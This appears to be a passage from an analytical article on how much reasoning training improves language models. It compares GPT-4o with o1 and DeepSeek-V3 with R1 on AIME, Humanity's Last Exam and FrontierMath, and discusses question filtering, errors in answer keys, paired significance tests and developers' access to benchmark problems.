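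V3's other scores support the same conclusion. In DeepSeek's comparison, V3 scored 39.2% on the 2024 AIME, far above GPT-4o's 9.3% and the 16.0% of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On GPQA Diamond, V3's 59.1% fell between GPT-4o's 49.9% and Claude's 65.0%. V3 therefore stood out from other chat models in competition mathematics, a subject in which DeepSeek had trained it on a reasoning model's solutions. Most of V3's strength on the AIME seems to have come after pretraining, even though the pretraining text was rich in mathematics, because V3-Base scored only 15.6% at the start of R1-Zero's training.

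These figures allow a rough estimate of the error. If chat training without help from a reasoning model would have left V3 between 15.6% and 39.2%, R1's lead over that control would have been between 41 and 64 points. The published gap is at the bottom of that range. The upper end is probably too high, because ordinary chat training would at least have taught the model to state its answers clearly.

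A difference in testing, however, may have made the gap slightly too large. DeepSeek limited V3's answers to about 8,000 tokens when it scored the model for the technical report, and limited R1's to 32,768. V3's AIME score is the same in both papers, so DeepSeek probably did not retest it with the higher limit. V3 may have run out of space on some problems, but a chat model that seldom writes long answers would have lost little.

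V3 was fine-tuned on more examples than R1, many of them written by a reasoning model, yet it scored half as high on the AIME as V3-Base did after fine-tuning on R1's 800,000 examples. Part of the reason may be that R1's examples came from a better teacher. Another is that DeepSeek wanted V3 to give concise answers and considered the early R1's solutions too long, so V3 learned some of that model's ability to solve problems but much less of its habit of working at length.

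### OpenAI's text in the pretraining data

DeepSeek describes R1-Zero's training as pure reinforcement learning. It also discloses that some web pages in V3-Base's pretraining data contained "a significant number of OpenAI-model-generated answers", but gives no count. It says that in the final phase of pretraining it used only ordinary web pages and e-books and did not deliberately add synthetic data from OpenAI. The same disclosure appears in the supplement to the version Nature published, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025).

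Learning to predict a chatbot's answers teaches a model to imitate that chatbot, so V3-Base may have received a weak form of distillation during pretraining, and with it some benefit from OpenAI's own pretraining and human feedback. Many of those answers would have been worked solutions to problems, since people often ask chatbots for these. Guo and colleagues themselves suggest that V3-Base had seen a large volume of reasoning, which let it produce plausible solutions, and that reinforcement learning could then select the good ones.

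R1-Zero's training after pretraining can still fairly be called "pure" reinforcement learning, because DeepSeek gave the model no solutions to copy. But the result doesn't show that reinforcement learning created the ability to reason from human text alone, because V3-Base had already seen a chatbot's worked solutions during pretraining. The same 10,400 steps might have achieved less with a base that hadn't. How much less is unknown, because nobody has trained a second V3-Base without those solutions.

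The OpenAI text matters less to the gap between V3 and R1 than the distillation into V3 does. Both models share the base trained on that text, so it cannot by itself explain why one outscores the other. It could only have changed the size of the gap by affecting how well the base responds to each kind of post-training.

The dates also rule out the most damaging possibility, that the crawled answers came from o1. V3-Base's data end in July 2024, and OpenAI released o1-preview in September, so the answers would have come from ordinary chat models. DeepSeek also ran a check with Qwen2-Math-7B, a small mathematics model that Alibaba had released in August 2024. After about 10,000 updates of reinforcement learning, it scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, against 7.9% for Alibaba's own chat version. On the 2025 contest, the scores were 18.1% and 4.6%.

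DeepSeek concludes that a model can develop reasoning strategies without having seen the output of a reasoning model, and the experiment supports this. However, answers from older OpenAI models were common on the web by 2024, so Alibaba could have collected them as easily as DeepSeek did. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether imitating ordinary chatbots helped.

### What the training cost

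DeepSeek used 2.664 million GPU-hours on Nvidia H800 chips to pretrain V3-Base, and another 119,000 to extend the length of text it could handle. Training R1-Zero took 101,000 GPU-hours, training R1 took 41,000, and creating the fine-tuning data took 5,000. The total of 147,000 is about 5.5% of the pretraining figure. DeepSeek puts the cost at $294,000, assuming a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, which is less than a third of the $1 million estimate that Epoch AI had cited. This is in addition to roughly $6 million for the base model, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

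GPU-hours are only a rough measure of compute, because a processor generating text one token at a time leaves much of its capacity idle. Token counts provide another measure. If every R1-Zero attempt had reached the length limit, the model would have written about 0.21 trillion tokens, or 1.4% of the 14.8 trillion in the pretraining data. Reinforcement learning does more arithmetic per token, since the model must write each attempt and then learn from it, but most attempts were far shorter than the limit. By either measure, R1's gains came with a small addition to the total training compute, well within the 20% that Epoch AI thought likely for the first reasoning models.

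The 147,000 hours cover only the final runs, not the research that led to them. DeepSeek's cost table omits its first experiments, which used a 30-billion-parameter model and older A100 chips. It also omits the reinforcement learning that DeepSeek tried on several other networks, the abandoned attempts to reward individual steps and to search through possible solutions as a chess program searches through moves, the early R1 that helped to train V3, and staff and annotators. V3's figure also excludes earlier research, so the ratio of 5.5% is a reasonable comparison of final runs. A company that already had V3-Base and DeepSeek's published recipe might spend about $300,000 repeating the work, but DeepSeek must have spent more than that finding out what worked.

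## What do the pairs show on Humanity's Last Exam?

o1 scored about three times as high as GPT-4o on Humanity's Last Exam, and chance in the sampling of questions does not explain the difference. How much better o1 really is remains unclear, because the makers kept only questions that leading models, including these two, had mostly failed, and because some of the answer keys are wrong. The results for DeepSeek's pair are incomplete: Phan and colleagues tested R1 but not V3.

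R1 cannot read images, so Phan and colleagues tested it on the text-only questions, about 86% of the exam. They also reported the OpenAI models' scores on those questions.

| Model | Full exam | Text-only questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| o1 | 8.0% | 7.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | not tested | not tested |
| DeepSeek-R1 | – | 8.5% |

By Miller's formula, o1's text-only lead of 5.5 points has a 95% confidence interval of about 4.2 to 6.8. R1's lead of 0.7 points over o1 is smaller than its standard error of 0.8, so the exam results don't justify ranking either reasoning model above the other.

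Scores from different versions of the exam are hard to compare. Fortune (2025) reported roughly 9% for both o1 and R1 on an early version with more than 3,000 questions. Scale AI and its partner settled on the present 2,500 questions in April 2025. Scores changed little, but even a small change matters when the lead is about 5 points.

The GPT-4o in the table is the November 2024 version, so the control may have had some reasoning training too. How the exam's makers chose their questions probably matters more.

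### How the makers chose the questions

The makers tested each submitted question on several leading models. An exact-match question, which has a short written answer, passed only if GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 all got it wrong. If it was text-only, o1-mini and o1-preview also had to get it wrong. A multiple-choice question could pass even if one model got it right, since that model might have guessed. This process, called adversarial filtering, keeps only questions that chosen models failed when the benchmark was built.

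Scale AI counted more than 70,000 submissions, of which about 13,000 passed the filter and went on to human reviewers with graduate degrees. If the models solved a question, its author could make it harder and resubmit it.

The exam's makers used both models in the OpenAI pair, but neither DeepSeek model, to select its questions. R1 came out in January 2025, after the deadline for submitting questions for prizes.

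For GPT-4o and o1, the exam therefore comes close to measuring how often a model succeeds on a second attempt at questions it failed the first time, which is narrower than ability on expert questions. A model that gave the same answers each time would score zero on the exact-match questions, however many of the rejected questions it had solved.

GPT-4o's two scores in the table imply that it got about 5% of the image questions right, roughly twice its rate on text. This may be partly because the filter was more lenient for image questions, which four models had to get wrong, compared with six for text-only exact-match questions. But there are only about 350 image questions, and they may be easier for GPT-4o in some other way.

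### A worked example of the filter

An invented example shows how filtering can shrink the gap between two models. Suppose that the makers have a large pool of candidate questions and filter it with one weak model and one strong model. The pool contains three types of question:

| Type of question | Share of pool | Weak model's chance | Strong model's chance | Chance that both fail | Share of finished test |
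|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard for both | 80% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.960 | 94.5% |
| Hard only for the weak model | 10% | 0.02 | 0.7 | 0.294 | 3.6% |
| Manageable for both | 10% | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.150 | 1.8% |

On the whole pool, the models' true scores would be

weak: 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 6.8%

strong: 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 15.6%

The makers now give each model one attempt at every question and keep only the questions that both fail. A question that is very hard for both survives with probability 0.98 × 0.98, or 0.960. One that is hard only for the weak model survives with probability 0.98 × 0.3, or 0.294, because the strong model usually solves it. Multiplying each survival rate by the type's share of the pool, and dividing by the 81.3% of questions that survive overall, gives the last column. When both models take the finished test, they score

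weak: 0.945 × 0.02 + 0.036 × 0.02 + 0.018 × 0.5 ≈ 2.9%

strong: 0.945 × 0.02 + 0.036 × 0.7 + 0.018 × 0.7 ≈ 5.7%

The filter cut the strong model's lead from 8.8 points to 2.8, although neither model changed. It removed only 19% of the pool, but that included 78% of the questions the strong model could usually solve. The ratio between the scores fell less sharply, from 2.3 to 2.0.

Humanity's Last Exam rejected more than 80% of submissions, so the effect on o1's lead could be larger than in this example. Its 5.3-point lead on the finished exam is compatible with a much larger lead on the questions that specialists first thought of asking. Estimating that lead would require each model's results on the rejected questions.

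The example assumes that a model's second attempt is independent of its first on a given type of question. Real models often repeat their earlier answers, and some do so more than others. Two models could each average 50% on the same ten questions, one by having an even chance on every question and the other by always solving the same five and failing the rest. If the makers filter the set separately for each model, removing the questions it solves on one attempt, the first model will still average 50% on its remaining questions and the second will score zero.

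This could have favoured o1. GPT-4o ran at a temperature of 0, which makes a model's answers vary less between runs, while o1 ran at a temperature of 1. Some of o1's lead may therefore come from its answers varying more rather than from greater ability. That is unlikely to be the main reason, because o1 is also far ahead on tests that nobody filtered against it, such as the AIME. But this effect works in the opposite direction from the shrinkage in the example, so the 5.3 points are not strictly a lower bound on the gain.

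### Models outside the filter

If the makers did not use a model in the filter, the filter lowers its score only to the extent that its strengths match those of the models they did use. In the example, a third model with the same chance as the strong model on each type of question would also score 15.6% on the pool and 5.7% on the finished test, because the filter has removed most of the questions it would have solved.

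Suppose instead that the third model is good at different things. It solves 70% of the questions in one part of the pool and 2% of everything else. That part is a quarter of the "very hard for both" group and 20% of the whole pool, so the model's true score is again 15.6%. Nearly all the questions it is good at stay in the test, because the other two models almost always fail them. They make up 23.6% of the finished test, and the third model scores 18.1%. Three equally able models could therefore score 5.7%, 5.7% and 18.1% on this test, depending on how much their strengths overlap.

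R1 probably resembles the copy of the strong model more than the specialist. DeepSeek trained it mainly on mathematics, programming and other problems with checkable answers, much as OpenAI seems to have trained o1, so the filter must have removed many questions that R1 could have solved. But the filter also removed the questions that o1 happened to solve, some of which R1 would have failed. Equal scores on the exam are therefore not good evidence that the two models were equally able. o1 might have scored higher than R1 on an unfiltered set.

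Scores on Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Text Only)* (2025), a leaderboard dated 1 April 2025, support this account. Llama 3.2 90B Vision, an open chat model from Meta that the exam's makers did not use in the filter, scored 5.5%. o1-mini, which they did use, scored 4.1%, although it is a reasoning model and much better at mathematics. GPT-4o's text-only score in the exam paper is even lower, at 2.3%, though few people would have called it a weaker model than Llama 3.2. The difference between Llama 3.2 and o1-mini is about 2.4 standard errors, so it is probably not due to chance, and the filter is the most natural explanation.

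Other scores on the same leaderboard give a rough estimate of the missing V3 score. Five ordinary chat models that were not used to filter the questions scored between 3.8% (Gemini 1.5 Flash) and 5.5% (Llama 3.2), with Claude 3 Opus, Qwen2-VL-72B and an experimental Gemini 2.0 Flash in between. R1 scored 8.6%. If V3 had scored in this range, R1's lead over it would have been 3.0 to 4.7 points, somewhat smaller than o1's lead over GPT-4o. V3 was stronger in mathematics than most chat models of its time, so it could have scored above this range, which would make R1's lead smaller still.

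A measured V3 score would be better, but it would have to come from the same questions and judge as R1's. Phan and colleagues used OpenAI's o3-mini to decide whether each answer matched the key. The testing company Artificial Analysis uses its own judge prompt, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking*. A V3 score from Artificial Analysis is therefore comparable with that company's own R1 score, not with the 8.5% in the exam paper.

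R1 scores 6.2 points higher than GPT-4o, but this gap doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning training either. The two models also have different bases, and the exam's makers filtered the questions against GPT-4o but not against R1.

### Chance and scores near zero

Phan and colleagues expected models that had failed every exact-match question to get a few right on another run. They kept those questions instead of repeating the filter until no model could solve any, and they consider the true floor of model performance on the exam an open question. They therefore warn that small changes near zero are weak evidence of progress.

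About 24% of the exam is multiple-choice, which makes it harder to tell what a model with no ability would score. Picking options at random would earn 4.8% on the whole exam if every multiple-choice question had five options, and 2.4% if every one had ten. GPT-4o's total of 2.7%, which includes its exact-match answers, is within this range. A model can also do worse than random guessing on the multiple-choice questions, because the exam's makers removed many of those on which its preferred guess was right. GPT-4o's score is therefore consistent with almost no ability to answer the remaining questions.

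A model that wasn't used to filter the questions can still get some right by guessing. This may be why chat models as different as Claude 3 Opus and Qwen2-VL-72B both scored between 4% and 5%, in no clear order of general ability. It is another reason to expect V3 would have scored higher than GPT-4o without necessarily being better.

The ratio between two scores depends a good deal on the size of the floor. o1's 8.0% is three times GPT-4o's 2.7%, but if 2 points of each score came from luck, the remaining 6.0 points would be more than eight times the remaining 0.7. The difference would be 5.3 points either way. It is therefore better to say that o1 answered about five more questions per hundred correctly than to say that reasoning training tripled the model's ability.

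The warning about small changes applies less to o1's lead than to, say, a rise from 2.7% to 4%. The 5.3-point gain is more than eight times its standard error, and o1's total is well above what random guessing could produce. The exam is good evidence that o1 can answer some expert questions that GPT-4o cannot.

### Gains by subject

If reasoning training teaches a model to reason, the gain should be larger in mathematics than on questions that require factual recall. Other tests show this pattern. o1 scored 62 points higher than GPT-4o on the AIME, a mathematics exam, and 9 points higher on SimpleQA, which tests factual recall.

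On Humanity's Last Exam, o1's gains over GPT-4o are much less clearly concentrated in mathematics. They are spread widely across the subjects for which Phan and colleagues give separate scores. Mathematics makes up 41% of the questions, so if it accounted for the whole gain, o1 would have beaten GPT-4o by about 13 points in mathematics and matched it elsewhere.

One possible reason is that subject labels are a poor guide to what a question requires. A physics or chemistry question may need a long calculation, and a mathematics question may depend on knowing an obscure theorem. Reasoning training also seems to improve recall to some extent, judging by R1's SimpleQA score, which would be enough to explain modest gains in the humanities or biology.

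The filter probably also made the gains look more similar across subjects. Three of the six models that screened text-only questions were OpenAI reasoning models, which would have solved, and so removed, many of the mathematics problems on which reasoning training helps most. In the worked example, the filter removed 71% of the questions that were hard only for the weak model, but only 4% of those that were very hard for both. If many mathematics problems but few questions about ancient languages are hard only for the weak model, the finished exam will understate the gain in mathematics by far more than the gain in languages. The exam could then show a similar gain in each subject even if reasoning training had helped mathematics most.

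The subject scores are also imprecise. For a gap of 5.3 points, the 95% margin of error is about 1.9 points in mathematics (roughly 1,000 questions), 4.7 in chemistry (7% of the exam) and 6.2 in engineering (4%). o1's true gain in chemistry could therefore be nearly zero or almost twice its gain on the whole exam. Only a very large difference between subjects would have been detectable.

Dividing the questions by type would be a better test. Artificial Analysis (2026) announced on 27 October that it had replaced the exam in its main index with HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions split evenly between reasoning and knowledge. Running GPT-4o and o1 on each half would show more directly whether the gain is larger in reasoning. With 500 questions in each half, the margin of error on a 5.3-point gap would be about 2.8 points. The questions would still come from an exam whose makers had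 filtered them against both models.

### Errors in the answer key

A filter that keeps questions the models fail will also keep questions with the wrong answer in the key. A model that solves such a question gets no credit, so the question looks hard. Suppose 4% of the 70,000 submissions, or 2,800, had wrong keys, and nearly all of them passed the filter for this reason. They would have made up more than a fifth of the 13,000 questions that went to human reviewers.

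The exam's reviewers could not be relied on to catch every wrong answer. FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI agents for scientific research, audited the text-only chemistry and biology questions in July 2025. It concluded that evidence in peer-reviewed papers directly contradicted about 29% of the answers. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse combined human review with AI analysis, and that the exam's reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy in full.

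Phan and colleagues ran their own checks and found lower rates of expert disagreement, 15.4% for the public questions and about 18% for a subset in biology, chemistry and health. More than one expert reviewed each question. If one dissenting reviewer had been enough to count a question as disputed, the 18% would have risen to 25%, close to FutureHouse's figure. Much of the difference between the two audits therefore seems to come from how many experts must object before a question counts as wrong.

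A later audit, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), covered the whole exam. Specialists examined the problem, final answer and worked solution of every question, and several leading models attempted each one eight times. The researchers accepted 668 questions as written. For questions that seemed repairable, two teams of experts independently proposed corrections and other experts chose the final version, which produced 1,143 revised questions. The researchers could not settle the remaining 689, some of which needed specialist knowledge they lacked.

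More than 668 questions may have had correct answers, because Zhai and colleagues also looked for flaws in the worked solutions, which do not affect a model's score, and an unsettled question may be sound. Their test results give a better idea of how many errors mattered. Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average on the corrected exam, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions where the original problem or answer had been wrong. If the corrections made no difference elsewhere, roughly a quarter of the questions must have had errors that affected the score. This estimate may be somewhat high because Zhai and colleagues used the models' answers to find suspicious questions. That could have led them to find more of the errors that lowered scores than of those that raised them, although human experts made the final decisions.

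For GPT-4o and o1, wrong keys mostly make the gap smaller. Let e be the share of questions with a wrong key, and suppose that neither model ever matches a wrong answer. Then

measured gap = (1 − e) × gap on sound questions

If 15.4% of the questions are flawed, the measured 5.3-point difference corresponds to 6.3 points on the sound questions, and if 29% are flawed, it corresponds to 7.5 points. The ratio between the two scores stays the same because the errors reduce both in the same proportion.

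Correcting the answer keys might widen the gap further. A question with a wrong key could pass the filter without being difficult, so these questions resemble the original pool of submissions more than the rest of the exam does. The large gains that Zhai and colleagues found on questions with wrong keys fit this explanation. In the worked example, the strong model led by 8.8 points on the original pool and by 2.8 on the filtered test. If a similar pattern holds here, o1 would gain more than GPT-4o from the corrections.

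Wrong answer keys take more marks from models that can solve most of the questions with correct keys. One such model is Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which by autumn 2026 had the top score, 61.4%, on Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark*. For GPT-4o and o1, which solved less than a tenth of the exam, the filter probably distorted the comparison more than the wrong keys did. FrontierMath problems did not have to defeat a particular set of models, so they can test the OpenAI pair without this distortion.

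## What do the pairs show on FrontierMath?

GPT-4o solved at most one of 290 FrontierMath problems and o1 solved at least 25, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI and Epoch AI published very different scores for o3. DeepSeek's pair cannot be compared on FrontierMath because Epoch AI has published a score for V3 but not for R1.

### How Epoch AI runs the test

All the scores for the two original pairs come from Tiers 1–3. Epoch AI added Tier 4 in July 2025, after both pairs came out. The Tier 4 problem writers, mostly professors and postdocs, each spent weeks on a small research project and then condensed the result into a single problem, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news outlet 量子位.

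*FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024), which announced the benchmark, explains that the answers are large numbers or complicated mathematical objects, which a model should have less than a 1% chance of guessing without doing the mathematics. A model that only guessed would therefore average fewer than three correct answers in 290. On Humanity's Last Exam, by contrast, guessing could account for GPT-4o's whole score.

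Epoch AI lets the model run Python code any number of times before submitting an answer, for up to 30 seconds per run. Standard mathematical libraries are available, but nothing is saved between runs, so the model has to define everything again each time.

There is also a limit on the total number of tokens a model can read and write. In November 2025 Epoch AI raised it tenfold, to 1,000,000 per problem, because models were increasingly exceeding it. A model that reaches 660,000 must now submit an answer in its next message. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 would have had the earlier limit of about 100,000. Reasoning models are more likely than chat models to run out of tokens, so the lower limit may have made the gaps somewhat smaller.

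GPT-4o and o1 had the same tools and the same 100,000-token limit, but GPT-4o probably used less test-time compute, since chat models usually stop long before that limit.

### The comparison of late 2024

The first FrontierMath results showed almost no gap between GPT-4o and o1-preview. Besiroglu and colleagues tested six leading models in late 2024, including these two, and none solved more than 2% of the problems. Yet o1-preview was already well ahead on easier tests, with a Codeforces rating of 1258 against GPT-4o's 808.

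The test could hardly have detected a difference with so few correct answers. A score of 2% on 290 problems is about six solved, with a standard error of 0.8 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from about 0.4% to 3.6%, a range that includes scores several times as high as others.

A paired test uses the data better. It ignores the problems that both models solved or both failed, since these don't favour either model. Let b be the number of problems that only one model solved, and c the number that only the other solved. If the models are equally good, each of these b + c problems is as likely to fall on one side as on the other, like the toss of a coin. The chance of a split at least as uneven as the observed one, in either direction, is

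p = 2 × [C(b + c, 0) + C(b + c, 1) + … + C(b + c, m)] / 2^(b + c)

where m is the smaller of b and c, and C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i things from n. Statisticians call this the exact version of McNemar's test, and they commonly treat a p below 0.05 as evidence of a real difference.

Even this test could not have distinguished between two models that both scored below 2%. On 290 problems, each would have solved at most five, so the most uneven split possible is 5 to 0, which gives a p-value of 2/32, or about 0.06. The November 2024 version of the benchmark had only 180 problems. A score below 2% on that version means at most three correct answers, so the p-value would be at least 0.25.

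There is also a reason to expect small gaps near zero even when one model is a good deal better. Suppose that a typical problem takes 25 steps, that a model must get every step right, and that it does each step correctly with the same probability q. Its chance of solving the problem is q²⁵:

| Reliability per step (q) | Chance of solving the problem |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.4% |
| 0.85 | 1.7% |
| 0.90 | 7.2% |
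| 0.95 | 27.7% |

Reliability improves equally from each row to the next, but the score rises by 1.3 points, then 5.5, then 20.6. The figures are invented, and real models can notice and correct a wrong step. But the example shows how reasoning training could have made o1-preview considerably more reliable than GPT-4o without much effect on its score on this test.

### The later scores

By 2025 Epoch AI had a larger problem set and new code for running the models. Its published scores are rounded to whole percentages, but with 290 problems, each score matches only a few possible counts of solved problems.

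| Model | Released | Score | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August and November 2024 | 0% for both | 0–1 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 1% and 2% | 2–7 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 9% | 25–27 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 2% | 5–7 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | January 2025 | 8% | 22–24 |
| o3-mini, high effort | January 2025 | 11% | 31–33 |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 6% | 16–18 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 10% | 28–30 |

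For GPT-4o and o1, these counts are enough for a paired test, even without knowing which problems each model solved. In the case least favourable to o1, the one problem GPT-4o solved is not among the 25 that o1 solved. Even then, the 25-to-1 split gives a p-value below one in a million. The standard error of o1's score is 1.7 points, so its true lead on problems like these is probably between 6 and 12 points.

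The August and November versions of GPT-4o both scored 0% on FrontierMath, so the choice of control makes no difference. If OpenAI did train the November version on a reasoning model's chains of thought, the training did not measurably raise its score.

o1's improvement over o1-preview is harder to measure. The score rose from under 2% to 9%, but Epoch AI changed its code and problem set over the same period, so some of the gain may not be due to the model. However, GPT-4o stayed at the bottom under the new conditions, so the changes did not make the test easy for every model.

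The natural control for o3-mini would be GPT-4o mini, but Epoch AI has not published a score for it on these problems. GPT-4o mini was weaker than GPT-4o, which solved one problem at most, so nearly all of o3-mini's 8% to 11% is likely to be a gain over its control.

All these scores predate the corrections of June 2026. Besiroglu and colleagues had estimated from a second round of reviews that about 1 problem in 20 contained an error. 量子位 reports that OpenAI later found more errors than expected while testing its models. Epoch AI then used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 to flag suspicious problems, and mathematicians checked each one. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 123 of the 300 problems in Tiers 1–3 as corrected and 5 as removed.

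As on Humanity's Last Exam, wrong answer keys would have made o1's lead look smaller than it was. If the same share of the 290 private problems was faulty and no model could earn a point on those, o1's 26 or so correct answers would have come from only about 166 sound problems, a score of 16%. That is an upper limit, since some of the corrections may not have changed the answer.

### Two controls for o3

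The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 may have been built on GPT-4.1's base instead of GPT-4o's. It leads GPT-4o by 10 points but GPT-4.1 by only about 4, so more than half of the apparent gain depends on which base o3 used. GPT-4.1 is not a reasoning model, but it had extra training that GPT-4o lacked, and its data may have included some reasoning examples.

It isn't even certain that the 4-point lead is real. Taking the middle of each range, o3 solved 29 problems and GPT-4.1 solved 17. If we treat the two scores as independent, the standard error of the gap is 2.2 points, and the 95% interval runs from slightly below zero to 8.5. A paired comparison could settle the question, depending on how many problems both models solved. Its standard error is

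SE = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

where n is the number of problems. The result for three possible overlaps would be:

| Solved by both | Only by o3 | Only by GPT-4.1 | Standard error | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 12 | 0 | 1.2 points | 0.0005 |
| 10 | 19 | 7 | 1.7 points | 0.03 |
| 0 | 29 | 17 | 2.3 points | 0.10 |

The scores don't change from row to row, but the strength of the evidence ranges from weak to overwhelming. The last row is very unlikely, because both models would tend to solve the easier problems. o3's lead over GPT-4.1 is therefore probably real, but confirming this would require a list of the problems each model solved.

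A single run's score also depends partly on luck. Epoch AI's report *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two runs of GPT-5 Pro that each solved six Tier 4 problems. Together they solved eight, so each run solved two problems that the other missed. The runs used different tools, which may explain some of the disagreement. The paired test allows for luck, since it is as likely to favour one model as the other, but several runs of each model would give a more precise answer.

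o3 and o1 are too close to separate. o3 solved between one and five more problems, and even a split of 5 to 0 would not reach the usual threshold. This is surprising in view of OpenAI's own results for an o3 model a few months earlier.

### Why OpenAI reported 25% for o3

On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 had scored 25.2% on FrontierMath, The Decoder reported. Epoch AI measured 10% for the o3 model released in April 2025. The two tests used different problems, different conditions and probably different models.

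OpenAI may have used the 180 problems of the November 2024 version, according to Epoch AI, which itself used 290. If the larger set contains the smaller one, the choice of problems does not fully explain OpenAI's higher score. Even if all of the 28 to 30 problems that o3 solved for Epoch AI were among the 180, and o3 could also solve the ten public problems that Epoch AI leaves out of its scores, it would have at most 40 correct answers, or 22%, slightly short of OpenAI's 25.2%. Since 25.2% of 180 is not a whole number, OpenAI may have averaged several runs or used some other subset.

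Test-time compute probably explains more. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said o3 had scored above 25% in "aggressive test-time compute settings". Dataconomy notes that OpenAI's published results also included a lower figure, which matched Epoch AI's 10%. Epoch AI also suspects that OpenAI may have used a more powerful scaffold, the software around a model that runs its code, manages its attempts and chooses what to submit.

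OpenAI's results for o3-mini support this explanation. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* reports that o3-mini at high effort got 32% with a Python tool, and 20% when allowed eight tries. Epoch AI's score for o3-mini at high effort, also with Python, was 11%. The ratio between OpenAI's and Epoch's scores is about as large as for o3, even though o3-mini was already public. The problem set can't explain the gap either, since by the same generous calculation o3-mini would have reached only 24%. Something in how OpenAI ran the test must have helped a great deal, and it could have helped o3 as well.

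The model had changed too. The testers behind ARC-AGI wrote that every compute setting of the released o3 was smaller than the version they had tested, according to an April 2025 news report reprinted by BusinessGhana. Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said the released model was "more optimized for real-world use cases" and for speed. These changes would lower its score on very hard mathematics, though nobody outside OpenAI can tell by how much.

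OpenAI's 25% for the December model has no proper control. The gap between it and Epoch AI's 0% for GPT-4o includes whatever the scaffold and the extra attempts contributed, as well as any effect of reasoning training. To separate them, OpenAI would have had to run GPT-4o with the same scaffold and number of attempts. The 10% for the later o3 is better suited to a comparison, since Epoch AI tested the chat models in the same way, but the later o3 is less likely than the December model to share GPT-4o's base.

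### The missing score for DeepSeek-R1

In DeepSeek's pair, V3 scored 2% on FrontierMath, but R1 has no score. R1 is missing from the FrontierMath results that Epoch AI published in 2025 and from Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026), which draws on Epoch AI's data up to March 2026 and includes both V3 and the later V3.2. Epoch AI did test R1 on GPQA Diamond, where R1 scored 72% and V3 scored 57%.

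This is unfortunate, because V3 and R1 are the pair whose shared base is certain. R1 would not have needed a very high score to show a gain. If V3 solved six problems and R1 solved all of those, R1 would have needed 12 in total for the paired test to show a significant gain at the usual threshold. If R1 solved none of V3's six, it would have needed 17. That is 4% to 6% of the set, well below o1's score. R1 would probably have reached this level, since it roughly matched o1 on Humanity's Last Exam, but that is a guess based on a different test with a different kind of filter.

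V3's score is weak evidence about chat models in general, because DeepSeek had fine-tuned V3 on an early reasoning model's solutions. That might explain why it did better than GPT-4o, but the two models' scores could differ by as few as four problems.

Chinese models are hard to test partly because the problems have to stay private. Epoch AI ran DeepSeek-V3.2 in its thinking mode through Fireworks, an independent hosting company, instead of DeepSeek's own service. The connection failed so often that Epoch AI used only a random sample of 100 of the 290 problems in Tiers 1–3. At a score of 20%, for instance, the standard error would be 4.0 percentage points on 100 problems and 2.3 on all 290.

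According to Aigazine, Epoch AI found that Chinese open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, trailed the best models by about seven months on Tiers 1–3, with a clearer gap on harder problems. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3, a newer Chinese model, scored about 39% on Tier 4 when Epoch AI tested it in 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6% on that tier by September 2026. On the uncorrected Tiers 1–3, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 38% in late 2025. These models differ in pretraining, post-training and test-time compute, so their scores can't substitute for a score from R1.

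### OpenAI's access to the problems

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has seen most of it, which might have given its models an advantage. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 problems. It has all 300 problem statements and the solutions to 250. Epoch AI withholds the other 50 solutions so that it can test models on problems whose answers no developer has. OpenAI supported creating this holdout set.

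Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know of these terms. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement and received it shortly before the o3 announcement. It did not explain who owned the problems and who could see them until later. Epoch AI has acknowledged that it should have been more open with the contributors, and points out that it is free to test any model on the problems and publish the results.

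A shared base does not remove this possible confounder. GPT-4o's pretraining data end in 2023, before the problems existed, but reasoning training uses problems of this kind. OpenAI could have included FrontierMath problems in o1's training, but there is no evidence that it did. A model trained on most of the 290 problems and their answers would probably have solved far more than 9% of them. It is harder to rule out that OpenAI used the problems to choose between versions of a model, or commissioned similar ones for training.

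OpenAI has access to 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems in the original version, with their solutions, and Epoch AI holds out the other 20, which allows a partial check on whether access helped. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 of the 28 (18%) and 10 of the 20 (50%). If access had helped much, one would expect a higher score on the 28. However, the held-out problems may have been easier, which could hide a small benefit.

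Results from another company's model would help to separate difficulty from access. Let a be a model's score on the problems OpenAI can see and h its score on the held-out ones. For an OpenAI model and a rival of similar strength, the advantage from access is roughly

(a − h) for the OpenAI model − (a − h) for the rival

If the held-out problems are easier, both models should do better on them, so the difference in difficulty should cancel out. But an estimate from only 48 problems would be very imprecise, and even a precise result for GPT-5.2 Pro would be weak evidence about o1, which OpenAI trained a year earlier.

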